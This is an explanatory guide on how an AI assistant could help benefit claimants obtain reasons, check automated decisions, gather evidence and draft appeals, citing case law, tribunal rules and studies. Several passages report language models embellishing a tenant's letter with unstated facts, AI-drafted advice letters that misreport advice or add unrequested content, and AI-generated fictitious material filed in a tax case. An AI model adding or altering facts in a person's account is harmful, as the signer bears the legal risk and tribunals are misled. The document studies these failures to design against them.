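*Archie Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026) offers a workable standard for handling confidential material. The US District Court for the District of Colorado allowed parties to put such material into an AI tool only if the provider's contract bars training on the data, limits disclosure and allows deletion on request. The court acknowledged that this rules out most free and cheap tools and may disadvantage people who can't afford better ones. A charity that runs an assistant can negotiate such a contract once for all its users.

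A claimant's name may also become public. In the Upper Tribunal's *GB v SSWP (UC)* (2026), the judge explained that since a change of practice on 30 March, people who want anonymity should apply for it. The judge granted anonymity to a man with autism, ADHD and anxiety who hadn't asked for it, reasoning that he had probably expected it and that unexpected publication might harm him or make him withdraw from the process. The assistant should raise the question of anonymity before any appeal to that tribunal.

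### When a challenge can make things worse

An appeal can reduce or stop a benefit, as Age UK warns, because a tribunal can reopen the whole award. People have no award to lose only if the agency refused their claim outright.

Suppose a claimant receives £70 a week. Her adviser estimates a 50% chance that a challenge will raise her award to £110, a 40% chance of no change and a 10% chance that it will end.

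| Outcome | Chance | Weekly benefit | Change | Chance × change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase | 50% | £110 | +£40 | +£20 |
| No change | 40% | £70 | £0 | £0 |
| Award ends | 10% | £0 | −£70 | −£7 |
| Average | | £83 | | +£13 |

The average gain is £13 a week, but over a year she would actually receive £2,080 more, the same as now, or £3,640 less. If she has savings or a working partner, she might reasonably go ahead. If the £70 a week pays for the family's food, a one-in-ten chance of losing it may be too much, and stopping would not be a mistake.

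The percentages are also uncertain. If the chance of losing the award is really 20% and the chance of no change is 30%, the average gain falls to £6. Other income may depend on the award. In Britain, a relative can get carer's allowance only while the person they look after receives a qualifying disability benefit, so losing the award could cost the household two payments.

The assistant should tell her that of ten people in her position, about five would get more, four would see no change and one would lose the whole award. Then it should ask how she would manage in the first month without the money. It shouldn't recommend the challenge just because the average is positive.

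If the deadline is close and she can't decide, a protective filing keeps the option open, but there is a risk that the agency may reach a new decision before she withdraws. The assistant has to tell her this before she files, and find out how she can withdraw and by what date.

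## Obtaining the reasons and checking the decision

Once the claimant has sent the first filing and dealt with any emergency, the assistant can start to work out whether the decision is right. The notice seldom contains enough information for this. If the agency demands £1,140 because of her July earnings, she still needs to know which earnings it counted, where it got the figure and how it calculated the debt. Her right to that information depends on where she lives, and several of the relevant laws have changed since 2025.

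### What a claimant can demand

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. If software alone made a decision with serious effects, they can generally also contest it and have a human review it. These rights may apply even if an agency says that its software only produces a score and an official decides. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as the decision if lenders rely on it heavily. In Dun & Bradstreet, decided in February 2025, the court ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. According to the German data protection blog datenschutz-notizen, a formula isn't enough because the answer has to address the individual case, including how different data could have changed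 the result. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but only to high-risk systems. The rules that classify benefits systems as high-risk start on 2 December 2027, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, so a claimant can't yet count on Article 86.

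Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened it. A claimant can still make a subject access request for the data an agency holds about her, but the agency only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lifted the general ban on fully automated decisions and required safeguards instead. If a significant decision had "no meaningful human involvement", the agency must tell her about it, let her respond and contest it, and provide human intervention. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, these rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply retroactively. Ministers can define meaningful involvement by regulation. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information, began consulting on its own guidance in March. A statutory procedure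 for data protection complaints took effect on 19 June, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. Outside data protection law, a benefit claimant whose notice gives no reasons can ask the department for a written statement of them.

Australian law gives claimants no general right to an explanation of an automated decision, but they can request their file under freedom of information law, and many decisions carry a right to written reasons. Where an Australian statute requires written reasons, they must set out the findings on material facts and refer to the evidence for them (Brandes 2026, *Record Sufficiency*). An agency that had only an averaged annual income would struggle to do this for a claimant's income in a particular fortnight. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, must also disclose in their privacy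 policies which kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make or substantially help to make, and what kinds of personal information the programs use. The policy can show a claimant that software was probably involved, but not what it did in her case.

In the United States, claimants rely mainly on constitutional due process and the rules of each benefit programme. A household that appeals a food benefit decision, for example, can examine the documents the agency will use before the hearing. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the best-known case on formulas, a federal court in Idaho ruled in 2016 that the state had violated due process by using a budget formula to cut Medicaid support for adults with developmental disabilities without giving them a fair way to understand and challenge the result. This was a trial court's ruling, so courts in other states can follow it but don't have to.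 Also in 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing even though the defendant, Eric Loomis, couldn't verify how the software had calculated it. An American claimant therefore has a good argument for seeing the calculation behind a cut to her benefits, but not a guaranteed right to see the software.

### What to ask for

A good request works under any of these laws because it asks for facts about one decision. For the British debt in the earlier example, the assistant could draft this:

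> Please send me the following about your decision of 5 October 2026 that I must repay £1,140:
>
> 1. Every earnings figure you used, where it came from, when you received it and which dates it covers.
> 2. Your calculation for each payment period, and the regulation you applied.
> 3. Any risk score or data match that led to the decision, and what it means.
> 4. What the software decided, and what an official checked before you sent the notice.
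> 5. Copies of the records you relied on.

The dates matter because a correct annual figure can still produce a false debt. The question about officials helps establish which rights she has, since many of the safeguards apply only when no human was meaningfully involved. It covers what the official checked because an agency could truthfully say that an official approved the decision even if that person had clicked through 200 cases in an hour.

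Brandes proposes a useful test for the reply. Someone with only the decision record and the documents it cites should be able to explain the decision, see what it does and doesn't establish, work it out again and challenge it. If the assistant can't recalculate the £1,140 from what the agency sent, something is missing, and the assistant should write back to ask for it.

Standard forms often fail this test. Brandes examined 25 statements in which online platforms explained, as EU law requires, why they had restricted a post or an account. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item broke the rule. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the coding. Platforms aren't benefits agencies, but a benefits notice built from stock paragraphs can have the same gap. A complete record can also be false, so the request covers copies of the underlying documents as well as the agency's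 summary.

The assistant should keep the agency's first explanation and compare later ones with it. American courts judge a federal agency on the reasons it gave when it acted, and treat new reasons with suspicion. In a British benefits appeal, the panel decides afresh, so the agency can still win by giving a better reason later. But if an agency first attributes an overpayment to undeclared wages and then to undeclared savings, the claimant can fairly ask what evidence it had when it demanded repayment.

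A short letter also gets a faster answer. In May 2026 the ICO published guidance for British public authorities that receive requests drafted with AI. Officials had told the regulator that such requests were often long and repetitive, asked for more than the person wanted and misquoted the law. The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* tells authorities that a request is still valid if AI wrote it or if it contains mistakes. They can ask the person to clarify it, and can refuse it if answering would cost too much or if someone uses AI to send much the same request repeatedly. The ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) says that none of this changes the law.

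The ICO's guidance covers freedom of information requests, which are for an authority's general records, while a claimant asks for her own file through a subject access request. Its advice to ask only for what she needs, in a few clear lines she has checked herself, applies to both. An assistant can write ten pages in seconds, so it needs a built-in limit on length. It should use a freedom of information request for information that isn't about her, such as the manual for a data-matching program or the share of its matches that proved correct. The ICO also says that the prompts officials type into AI tools for work, and the answers they get, count as recorded information. If an official used a chatbot to summarise her medical evidence, she can ask for that summary with the rest of her file.

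Agencies sometimes refuse to explain a decision because a supplier treats its software as a trade secret. In EU cases, under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the company gives the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Elsewhere, the assistant can narrow the request, for example to the wage figures the agency holds about the claimant. She rarely needs the source code to check a debt, and the agency has a weak case for withholding her own wage data.

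A British agency normally has a month to answer a subject access request and can extend that in complex cases, so the claimant shouldn't wait for the reply before filing her challenge.

### Evidence as well as explanations

An agency can explain its decision clearly and still leave the claimant unable to challenge it. Stewart gives the example of a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73. She knows why the agency acted, but she can't check the inputs, compare herself with similar people or find out whether a corrected fact would change the score.

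Stewart's survey of 168 legal disputes, described earlier, found that challengers without evidence almost always lost. It also tested whether good explanations helped. Stewart searched legal databases, regulators' enforcement records, academic surveys and journalism for disputes between 2012 and 2025 in which an algorithm had contributed materially to a harmful decision. Stewart classed a case as full access if the challengers obtained the inputs, the outputs and either the system's logic or comparable cases. Success meant a favourable ruling, a court order, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

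Among challengers who had at least some of the evidence, 94% of those with a detailed explanation succeeded, as did 94% of those with no explanation. All four challengers who received a detailed explanation but no evidence lost. The survey's list of government benefits cases shows a similar pattern. Of the 23 cases that had ended, all 20 with access to evidence succeeded. Only one of the three without access did, when California reversed mass lockouts from unemployment accounts after a public outcry.

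These figures probably overstate how much access helps. One researcher coded every case, and coded borderline cases as partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system. People with strong cases are more likely to be able to make such claims. The tables also give both 11 and 13 as the number of cases without access that had ended. The benefits list includes disputes over school exam grades and the Post Office's accounting software, and it counts all of Robodebt as one case. The four cases with an explanation but no evidence are too few to prove much, but they fit what happened to claimants who received an averaged debt notice and had nothing to check it against.

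Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, reach a similar conclusion by analysing the explanations themselves. A common kind, called a counterfactual, describes a small change that would have led to a different result. Suppose a parent learns that a fraud model would have passed her application if she had lived three kilometres closer to the nursery. Freiesleben and colleagues show that she can't conclude the model is wrong about her just because this sounds absurd. If her intuition is sound, the model must be wrong about somebody with similar characteristics, but it may still be right about her.

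They argue that other evidence should change a decision even by the standards of the organisation that made it. An input may be false, and correcting it may reverse the result. The model may have left out decisive evidence, such as a receipt for childcare that the agency thinks never took place. Or equally accurate models may disagree about the person, which leaves the agency no good reason to prefer the one that counts against her. The assistant should look for false inputs and missing evidence first, because a claimant can often supply a payslip or a receipt herself, but to show that equally accurate models disagree she would need the agency's data and somebody able to train models on it.

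Stewart proposes a new right that would produce more of this evidence. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the system. She could submit up to 50 altered versions of her own details and see how the score changed, without seeing the code. The organisation would have to use the same version of the software that made the decision. For fraud detection systems, a licensed representative would run the tests for her, because open testing could teach people how to avoid being caught. If this right existed, an assistant could choose sensible alterations and record the results. Anyone with the correct figures can already check many benefit calculations without test access, because the rules are public.

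### Five kinds of error

When the file arrives, the assistant should look for a specific error, because a general complaint of unfairness gives an official nothing to correct. Most errors in automated decisions fall into five types.

| Error | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong person | Another woman's wages appear in the claimant's record because somebody mistyped an insurance number | Names, addresses, employers and identity numbers |
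| Wrong data | The system counts one job twice because the employer's name has two spellings | Each figure against payslips and bank statements |
| Wrong period | Wages from before the claim appear in benefit fortnights | Dates of work and payment against benefit periods |
| Wrong rule | The agency applies the ordinary income limit to a household that qualifies for a higher one | The regulation in force on the date of the decision |
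| Unsupported inference | The agency concludes from an outbound flight that a family has emigrated | Whether an innocent explanation would leave the same record |

Checking them in this order makes sense. If the wages belong to somebody else, it doesn't matter which fortnight they fall in. Identity and dates are also quick to check, while a dispute about the right rule may need an adviser. The assistant should still finish the list after finding one error, because a decision may contain several. If the agency corrects only the first, it may issue a smaller debt that is still wrong.

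The kind of error also determines what the claimant should send. A payslip can correct a wrong figure, but if the agency has drawn an unsupported inference from accurate records, more copies of the same records won't help her.

The check may also find a mistake in her favour, such as a job that the agency never recorded. The assistant should tell her before anyone else sees the calculation, since a challenge could expose the mistake. She may need advice about her duty to report it, and the assistant must not write a letter that denies the mistake.

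### Why rule code should do the sums

A language model is good at reading documents. It can find the gross pay and the dates in a badly lit photograph of a payslip, even if nobody has programmed it for that employer's layout. But it shouldn't calculate from memory what a claimant is owed. Even a model that almost never makes an arithmetic mistake might use last year's rate or leave out an exemption, and a reviewer couldn't tell from its answer where that happened.

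The model should extract the facts, and ordinary program code should apply the benefit rules. The model records each amount with its date and position on the page, and the claimant confirms each entry. The code then works out the benefit for each period, using the rates in force at the time and listing the regulation behind each step. The model explains the result in plain language without changing any figures. Lawyers can check the code against the regulations once and test it on cases with known answers whenever a rate changes.

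The code should first try to reproduce the agency's figure. In the simplified Robodebt example, entering the averaged income reproduces the agency's $2,600, and entering the real dates gives no debt. Because the first result matches, the assistant can say with some confidence that it is using the agency's rule and that the dates alone account for the difference. If the code can't reproduce the agency's figure, the assistant shouldn't announce an error yet, because the agency may have applied a deduction that the code lacks.

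### The study of California's food benefits

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a related system for CalFresh, California's name for the SNAP food benefit. The system is "neuro-symbolic" because it combines a neural network (here, a language model) with explicit logical rules.

The researchers had OpenAI's o1 model translate the CalFresh regulations into logical statements, each linked to its source, such as "if a household's gross income exceeds the limit for its size, the household is not eligible." For each case, the model then translated the county's explanation into the same vocabulary, and the researchers added the facts from the hearing record. A program called a solver tested whether all these statements could be true together. If they couldn't, it identified a small set of rules that caused the conflict.

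One case concerned a man in San Diego whose benefits the county stopped in 2020. He worked 14 hours a week at $12 an hour, and he received $900 in unemployment benefit every two weeks. The county multiplied his two-weekly amounts by 2.167 to get monthly ones:

| Income | Every two weeks | Monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $336 | $728.11 |
| Unemployment benefit | $900 | $1,950.30 |
| Total | $1,236 | $2,678.41 |

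The total exceeded both the ordinary one-person limit of $1,354 and the higher limit of $2,082 that applies to some households. The solver found that the county's explanation was consistent with the law. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the explanation that his income was too high, the solver reported a contradiction and named the income regulation.

They used the same method on 50 cases from California's public register of hearing decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. They tested each case twice, once with its real outcome and once with the outcome reversed. The solver classified every case correctly in four categories and 90% in the student category, and the researchers report an overall accuracy of 97.7%. It was worse at identifying the relevant regulation. On a scale where 1 means naming all the right provisions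 and no others, it scored 0.83 for citizenship but only 0.51 for income, the category that matters most for debts.

The test was easy because a reversed outcome contradicts its explanation. A county is unlikely to write that somebody earns too much and therefore qualifies. Real mistakes, such as counting a payment in the wrong month, leave an explanation that still sounds logical. The solver also takes the facts as given. If the county had mistakenly recorded the man's $900 as a weekly payment, the explanation would still have fitted the law. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla say that the system tests whether the stated reason could justify the decision, not whether the decision was correct. An assistant needs both checks, so it would also have to compare the recorded facts with payslips and bank statements.

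The San Diego case also raised a question that code can't answer, which was whether the man's unemployment benefit would continue. California counts future income only if the household and the county can be reasonably certain of it. At his hearing in September, the man said that the benefit might end that month. Without it, his monthly income would have been $728.11, well below both limits. The official who heard the case upheld the county's decision because the man was still receiving the payments, and told him that he could reapply at any time. In a case like this, the assistant should calculate the result with and without the benefit and show an adviser that eligibility depends on how certain the payments are. If the benefit then stops, the assistant should help the claimant reapply at once.

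### A debt with missing payslips

Claimants often have most, but not all, of their records. The assistant can still work out the largest debt that the missing records could show.

Suppose the student from the Robodebt example has found payslips for $12,400 of the $13,000 in her tax record, all covering the 13 fortnights when she wasn't claiming benefits. Bank statements show that she received no wages in 11 of her 13 benefit fortnights, but she has no records for the other two. The remaining $600 may have been overtime from when she wasn't claiming, or she may have earned some or all of it in those two fortnights.

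Under the simplified rule, the benefit falls by half of anything she earns above $100 in a fortnight. If she earned *a* dollars in one undocumented fortnight and *b* in the other, the overpayment is

½ × max(0, *a* − 100) + ½ × max(0, *b* − 100),

where *a* and *b* together can't exceed 600. The term max(0, *a* − 100) means the amount above $100, or zero if she earned less than that.

| Where the $600 belongs | First fortnight | Second fortnight | Debt |
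|---|---|---|---|
| All outside the benefit fortnights | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $400 outside them, the rest split evenly | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Split evenly between the two | $300 | $300 | $200 |
| All in one benefit fortnight | $600 | $0 | $250 |

The debt is highest if all the money falls in one fortnight, because she then gets the $100 allowance only once. The true debt is therefore between $0 and $250. The agency demanded $2,600, so at least $2,350 has no basis, whatever is in the missing records.

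The same reasoning works for more than two undocumented fortnights. If the unexplained income is between $100 and $1,100, the largest possible debt is half the amount above $100. The benefit falls to zero when income in one fortnight reaches $1,100, so for larger amounts the code has to spread the rest over other undocumented fortnights to find the maximum debt. The code should do this search because a language model that chose a plausible date for the missing $600 would be inventing evidence.

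The upper limit is only as reliable as the records behind it. If the student forgot to mention a second bank account, the 11 fortnights might not be as clear as they look. The assistant should ask about other accounts and cash jobs before it gives her the figure.

### From the range to a merits estimate

A merits estimate is the assistant's stated judgement of how likely a challenge is to succeed. In this case "succeed" could mean that the agency reduces the debt or that it cancels it, and the two aren't equally likely. The assistant should estimate them separately:

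> Your records show that at least $2,350 of the $2,600 is wrong, so you have a very strong case for reducing the debt. You may owe anything from nothing to $250, depending on two fortnights for which we have no records.

The first part follows from arithmetic, as long as the tribunal accepts her payslips and bank statements. Whether the tribunal cancels the whole debt depends on law and on facts nobody has yet established. She has a good argument for cancelling all of it, because the agency has to show that she was overpaid, and an annual total can't show that she earned more than $100 in either fortnight. But the panel may ask her whether she worked then, and if she remembers a shift she has to say so. The assistant should ask her the same question before it estimates her chances, and it should give a percentage for this part only if it has results from similar cases.

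The range also shows which record to look for next. A bank statement for the two missing fortnights could narrow it a good deal, but it would show her pay after tax, and the payment date may be a week or two after she did the work. The employer's payroll record would show when she worked and what she earned before tax, and the agency can ask for it if she can't get it.

If she decides that the last $250 isn't worth a hearing, she can ask the agency to recalculate the debt and offer to pay whatever it can prove. The agency's 10% penalty, if it applied, would be at most $25 on a $250 debt. If the payroll record then shows a single $600 shift in a benefit fortnight, the assistant should tell her that she owes $250 and now has little chance of cancelling the whole debt.

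## Gathering evidence and presenting the case

Payslips and bank statements can show a tribunal that most of the student's $2,600 debt is wrong. For the two benefit fortnights without records, the tribunal will have to rely on what she remembers. An assistant can easily spoil that evidence by asking leading questions.

### Asking without planting answers

The assistant should start the interview with an open question, such as "What work did you do that year?", and let the person answer in full before asking specific questions based on the legal test. The person may mention a second job or a month in hospital that a checklist would have missed.

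The wording matters even more in disability cases, where much of the evidence is the claimant's own account. For the mobility part of PIP, someone who can walk more than 20 metres but no more than 50 without an aid scores eight points, which is enough for the standard award. A distance counts only if the person can cover it safely, to an acceptable standard, as often as reasonably needed and in a reasonable time. A leading question on this criterion would be:

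> You can't walk more than 50 metres without being in pain, can you?

A neutral question would be:

> Think of a walk you often took around the time of the decision. Where did you start and finish, and what happened on the way?

The leading question contains the threshold, the symptom and the expected answer. If she just says yes, an adviser learns nothing about how she walks, and she may struggle to explain her answer at a hearing. The neutral question prompts her to describe a route, which the assistant can measure on a map. The assistant can then ask how long the walk took, how she felt afterwards, whether she could have done it again that day, and how many days in a typical week were like that. Each of these questions covers part of the test without hinting at the answer.

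Someone with a good case can lose it if the assistant asks only open questions. A person who has been in pain for years may say she gets around fine, because she stopped going to the shops long ago. She also can't know that the time a walk takes is relevant unless someone tells her. The assistant should explain the test after she gives her first account, and keep that account so that an adviser can see what she changed. Other people's examples, like those in Advicenow's forms, help someone who doesn't know what to include. The assistant should show them only after she has described her own difficulties, because she may otherwise copy them.

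At the end of the interview, the assistant reads the account back in short sentences. It asks what is wrong or missing rather than "Is that right?", because a tired person will often just say yes. It must also preserve any doubts the person expressed. If the student said "I don't think I worked in January", the assistant must not change this to "I did not work in January".

### Linking each sentence to its source

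Every factual sentence in the appeal needs a source, which is either a document or the claimant's own statement. The assistant can keep a list like this one for the student, who in this version of the example stopped work on 29 December 2025 and claimed the benefit from the next day:

| Sentence | Source | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| She earned $12,400 from 1 July to 29 December | Payslips | Include |
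| Her bank account received no wages in 11 benefit fortnights | Bank statements | Include |
| She doesn't remember working from 30 December to 26 January | Her interview | Include in these words |
| The remaining $600 was overtime in December | None | Leave out and ask for the payroll record |

The software should block any sentence in the letter that has no source. If a record is still missing at the deadline, the letter should state what the person contesting the decision doesn't know.

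Someone still has to check that a linked document supports the sentence citing it, because the link proves only that the document exists. The bank statements show that no wages reached one account, but she could still have worked for an employer who paid her in cash. Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal (2026), which now hears benefit appeals, requires the person responsible for an AI-assisted document to check that the evidence it cites exists and that the references to it are accurate.

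The list also has to include facts that hurt the case. Suppose the student remembers a January shift that paid $300. Under the simplified benefit rule, she then owes at least $100 and still no more than $250. She should put the shift in her statement and ask the tribunal to reduce the debt instead of cancelling it, since she can still show that most of it is wrong.

An adviser should tell the claimant whether she has to volunteer a harmful fact that nobody has asked about, because the answer depends on the benefit and the tribunal. The letter must never say anything that the fact makes untrue, and she cannot hide the fact by editing a document. The British First-tier Tribunal, which hears benefit appeals, said in January 2026 that parties must submit documents unedited and explain anything they black out. If a deposit looks like wages but was a loan from her sister, she should send the whole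 page and explain the deposit.

### The limit on shaping facts

Presenting facts well means putting the most relevant ones first, cutting repetition and explaining how they meet the legal test. An assistant distorts the facts when it changes how often something happened, how bad it was or how certain it is, adds a detail the claimant never gave, or leaves one out so that the rest misleads. It may move "I stopped twice on the way to the bus" to the top of the letter, but it may not change the sentence to "I can hardly walk". The Australian tribunal forbids using generative AI to "make up, exaggerate, change, or add to a person's evidence".

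A model may do this without being asked. In *In With the Old*, Lauritsen and Westermann (2026) had one complete a tenant's letter about a water leak. The tenant had written "My computer was ruined." The model wrote that the computer was essential for personal and professional activities, and that its loss had caused financial harm and significant inconvenience. They didn't count this as an invented fact, because they counted only entirely new facts and thought such elaboration could be useful in an argument. But it could be dangerous in a benefit appeal. A claimant who had told the agency she was out of work would be signing a letter about her professional activities, which the agency could treat as evidence of an undeclared job.

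Other embellishments come from the user's instructions. Lee's *Will AI Replace Lawyers?* describes a police officer who asked AI for a victim's statement that would make "a judge or reader weep". An assistant should refuse a request like this and offer to ask the claimant for a specific example of what happened.

The claimant bears the risk of any false statement in the letter because she signs it. In Britain, knowingly making a false statement to obtain a benefit is a crime. A claimant who overlooked a false sentence the software added has not knowingly lied, but she may have to convince the agency of that when it has her signed letter and records that contradict it.

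One false detail can also make a panel doubt the rest of a claimant's account. In *YC v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (PIP)* (2026), a panel did its own research and relied on the incorrect result when it judged the claimant's credibility. The Upper Tribunal found this unfair because she had no chance to respond. That ruling does not help a claimant when the panel correctly finds that her assistant invented a detail.

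The safest design produces two documents. The claimant's statement contains her own words, which the assistant may transcribe but not rewrite. If a passage is unclear, the assistant asks her again. The appeal letter contains the argument and refers to the statement for anything only she can know. The assistant may draft this letter.

### Templates, free generation and a mix

A fixed template collects particular facts and inserts them into wording that a lawyer has already checked. LawHelp Interactive, an American service, produces over a million sets of documents a year, mostly in this way. A template can't invent a legal rule or change a date, but it gives people little help in writing a long account of what happened. Lauritsen and Westermann point to Washington State's online form for a domestic violence order, which has detailed questions followed by an empty box for the story.

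A language model that writes the whole letter can prompt the user for missing information and turn a confused account into clear prose, but it may alter the parts that have to stay exact.

Lauritsen and Westermann tested whether a model could fill gaps in a document that has set requirements. The paper appeared online in October 2026, but it comes from a 2025 workshop, and the model was a November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers wrote five flawed drafts each of a tenant's letter, a sale contract and an employment contract with a fixed template. The model compared each draft with the requirements and asked about what was missing. The researchers answered, and the model wrote a corrected version.

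| Document | Questions covered every gap | Final text followed the instructions | No entirely new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's letter | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sale contract | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Employment contract | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The model was good at identifying missing facts. Its only failure at this was treating the delivery date as the sale date, which is similar to confusing the day someone works with the day she gets paid. It did badly on the employment contract because it changed wording that the template was meant to keep unchanged, for example by adding dates, and because it once mishandled an optional section.

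Fifteen drafts are too few to give reliable rates, and the same two people wrote the drafts, answered the questions and judged the results. Newer models probably follow a template better, but a benefits service needn't depend on that. Combining ordinary code with a model suits appeals better than using either alone. The code can insert the decision date, the amount and the reference number, so the model never handles them. The model can look for gaps, ask questions and draft the argument from facts the claimant has confirmed.

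Lauritsen and Westermann suggest a chat that uses "leading questions" to gather material for a person's story, but this doesn't suit appeals. They expect critics to call such help "coaching the witness", and an assistant is easier to defend against that criticism if it asks neutral questions and keeps the answers.

### How much editing the drafts need

The best evidence on editing comes from the debt advice pilot mentioned earlier, in which AI drafted letters confirming what advisers had told their clients. Money Advice Trust's *Using AI to personalise customers' "Confirmation of Advice" letters* (2026) gives the detailed results. The AI worked from call transcripts and client records, guided by a model letter and quality standards. Twenty advisers took part in each of two rounds, which produced 191 and 370 letters.

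| Advisers' findings | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| The letter misreported the advice | 27.2% | 18.9% |
| It left something out | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| It included something it shouldn't have | 39.8% | 25.4% |
| Its wording was inaccurate or confusing | 28.9% | 27.0% |
| It had none of these problems | 34.6% | 46.2% |

Unwanted additions were more common than omissions in both rounds, so a reviewer should check especially carefully for unrequested sentences. Even in the second round, nearly one letter in five misreported the advice. Yet advisers rated only 7.3% of letters as unsuitable even after a quick edit, so they could fix most of the mistakes in two or three minutes.

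Unlike those advisers, a reviewer who didn't hear the claimant describe what happened in January can't tell whether a fluent sentence about it is true, so checking an appeal will probably take longer. The list of sources lets the reviewer compare each sentence with a payslip or the claimant's own words. The trust still plans to test whether the new letters lead to better results for clients.

### A one-page appeal

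An appeal letter needs to identify the decision, the error, the evidence and the outcome the claimant wants. One page is usually enough, with the documents attached. Sir Colin Birss, who will soon head the civil courts in England and Wales, has suggested a strict page limit for people without lawyers, because judges are struggling with AI-drafted claims, as Rose (2026) reports in *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*. The student's appeal could read:

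> I used [name of tool] to list the figures in my payslips and bank statements and to draft this page. I have checked it against the documents. Please review the decision of 7 September 2026, confirmed on 16 November, that I must repay $2,600 (document A). The agency wrongly spread my yearly wages of $13,000 evenly over 26 fortnights. This put $500 into each fortnight when I was on benefit (B), although I earned most of the money before my claim began on 30 December 2025. My payslips show that I earned $12,400 from 1 July to 29 December 2025 (C), and my bank statements show no wages in 11 of my 13 benefit fortnights (D). I have no records for the other two, from 30 December to 26 January, and I do not remember working then (my statement, paragraph 4). Even if I earned the remaining $600 in those weeks, I could not owe more than $250 (calculation, E). Please cancel the debt and any penalty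 based on it. If you find that I earned money in those four weeks, please reduce the debt to the amount the evidence proves. Please also ask the agency to obtain my employer's payroll record for that period.

The letter leaves out general complaints about automation, because the panel needs to know what went wrong with this debt. An adviser might also want to cut the sentence about $250, since the agency has to prove that the student was overpaid. But the agency can subtract $12,400 from $13,000 itself, and the panel can see from the sentence how little is in doubt. The student should hear both views and decide.

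### Approval before filing

Before the assistant files anything, the claimant has to approve the exact version it will send. If it just shows her a finished letter and a button, she may press the button without reading. The assistant should show each factual sentence beside its source and ask her to confirm or correct it. If she finds reading difficult, it should read the letter aloud instead. It should then ask her to say in her own words what she wants the tribunal to do. If the text changes later, the assistant should ask for her approval again.

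The Administrative Review Tribunal's *Checklist for using Generative AI in Tribunal Proceedings* (2026) ends with a useful question for her: "Does the final document reflect my own evidence, submission, or instructions?" She remains responsible for the answer. According to ICAEW's *Use of AI criticised in tax case*, Britain's Upper Tribunal didn't find a taxpayer highly culpable for submitting fictitious material generated by AI, because he had no legal training and may not have understood that it was false. But the tribunal warned that it may sanction parties as well as their representatives.

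### Telling the tribunal about AI

The assistant has to look up each tribunal's disclosure rule. The Administrative Review Tribunal's *President's speech Australian perspective AI and judging* explains that every court and tribunal in Australia makes its own.

That tribunal's own rules, which date from 20 August 2026, require people to disclose the use of generative AI to analyse information behind a statement of fact, to translate evidence, or to create images or recordings. The student's assistant extracted the figures she relies on, so her letter must disclose that. A sentence or two near the top can name the tool and explain where she used it and how someone checked the output. She can't rely only on the same tool for that check. For a translation, she should also say whether someone who knows both languages checked it and whether the original is available. If she breaks the rules, the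 tribunal may give the material less weight or ask her to correct it.

The state tribunal in New South Wales is stricter. According to Digital Watch's *Generative AI guidance issued by Australia's New South Wales tribunal*, parties may not use generative AI to produce or alter evidence, including their own statements. The Tenants' Union of NSW's *NCAT's procedural direction about Generative AI* (2026) says parties may generally use it to organise information if they keep personal details secure. The claimant should write her statement there herself or with a human adviser.

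The Social Security Tribunal of Canada, which hears benefits appeals, asks people to say whenever they have used AI. *Using artificial intelligence in appeals at the Social Security Tribunal*, in force since 9 July 2026, allows a tribunal member to limit the length of a claimant's arguments or question her about them and the cases she cites, so she shouldn't file an argument she can't explain.

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, published recommendations on AI use in October 2026. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) reports that ordinary witnesses would have to declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements. The council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), exempted transcription and spell-checking. Local Government Lawyer's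 *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* adds that lawyers would generally not have to declare AI use in their written arguments. The council also called for urgent work on guidance for people without lawyers.

These proposals don't cover benefit appeals. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Social Security and Child Support rules and guidance* includes recent guidance notes for those appeals, but they cover matters such as evidence from overseas, not AI. A short disclosure of AI use is still sensible where no rule exists. It may make a panel more sceptical of the argument, but the panel can see that the statement is in the claimant's own words.

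### Preparing for the hearing

Practice should get the claimant used to answering questions without teaching her what to say. The assistant can take the part of a panel member and ask about the weak points in her case. For the student, it might ask:

- What did you do in the four weeks after your job ended?
- Did anyone else pay you that year, in cash or into another account?
- Why don't you have bank statements for January?

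The assistant can tell a claimant that she answered a different question from the one asked, or that she described her health today when the panel needs to know about it on the date of the decision. It must not offer her a better answer. If she tells the assistant that she can't remember whether she worked in January, and later says that she didn't, it should point out the difference and ask which is true. If she then remembers a shift, she should correct her statement before the hearing, with an adviser's help if possible.

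The assistant can also prepare a printed sheet that lists her main points and the page of the case file that supports each one. It should explain who will be in the room and what she can ask for. For instance, if the panel mentions something it looked up itself, she can ask to see it and respond.

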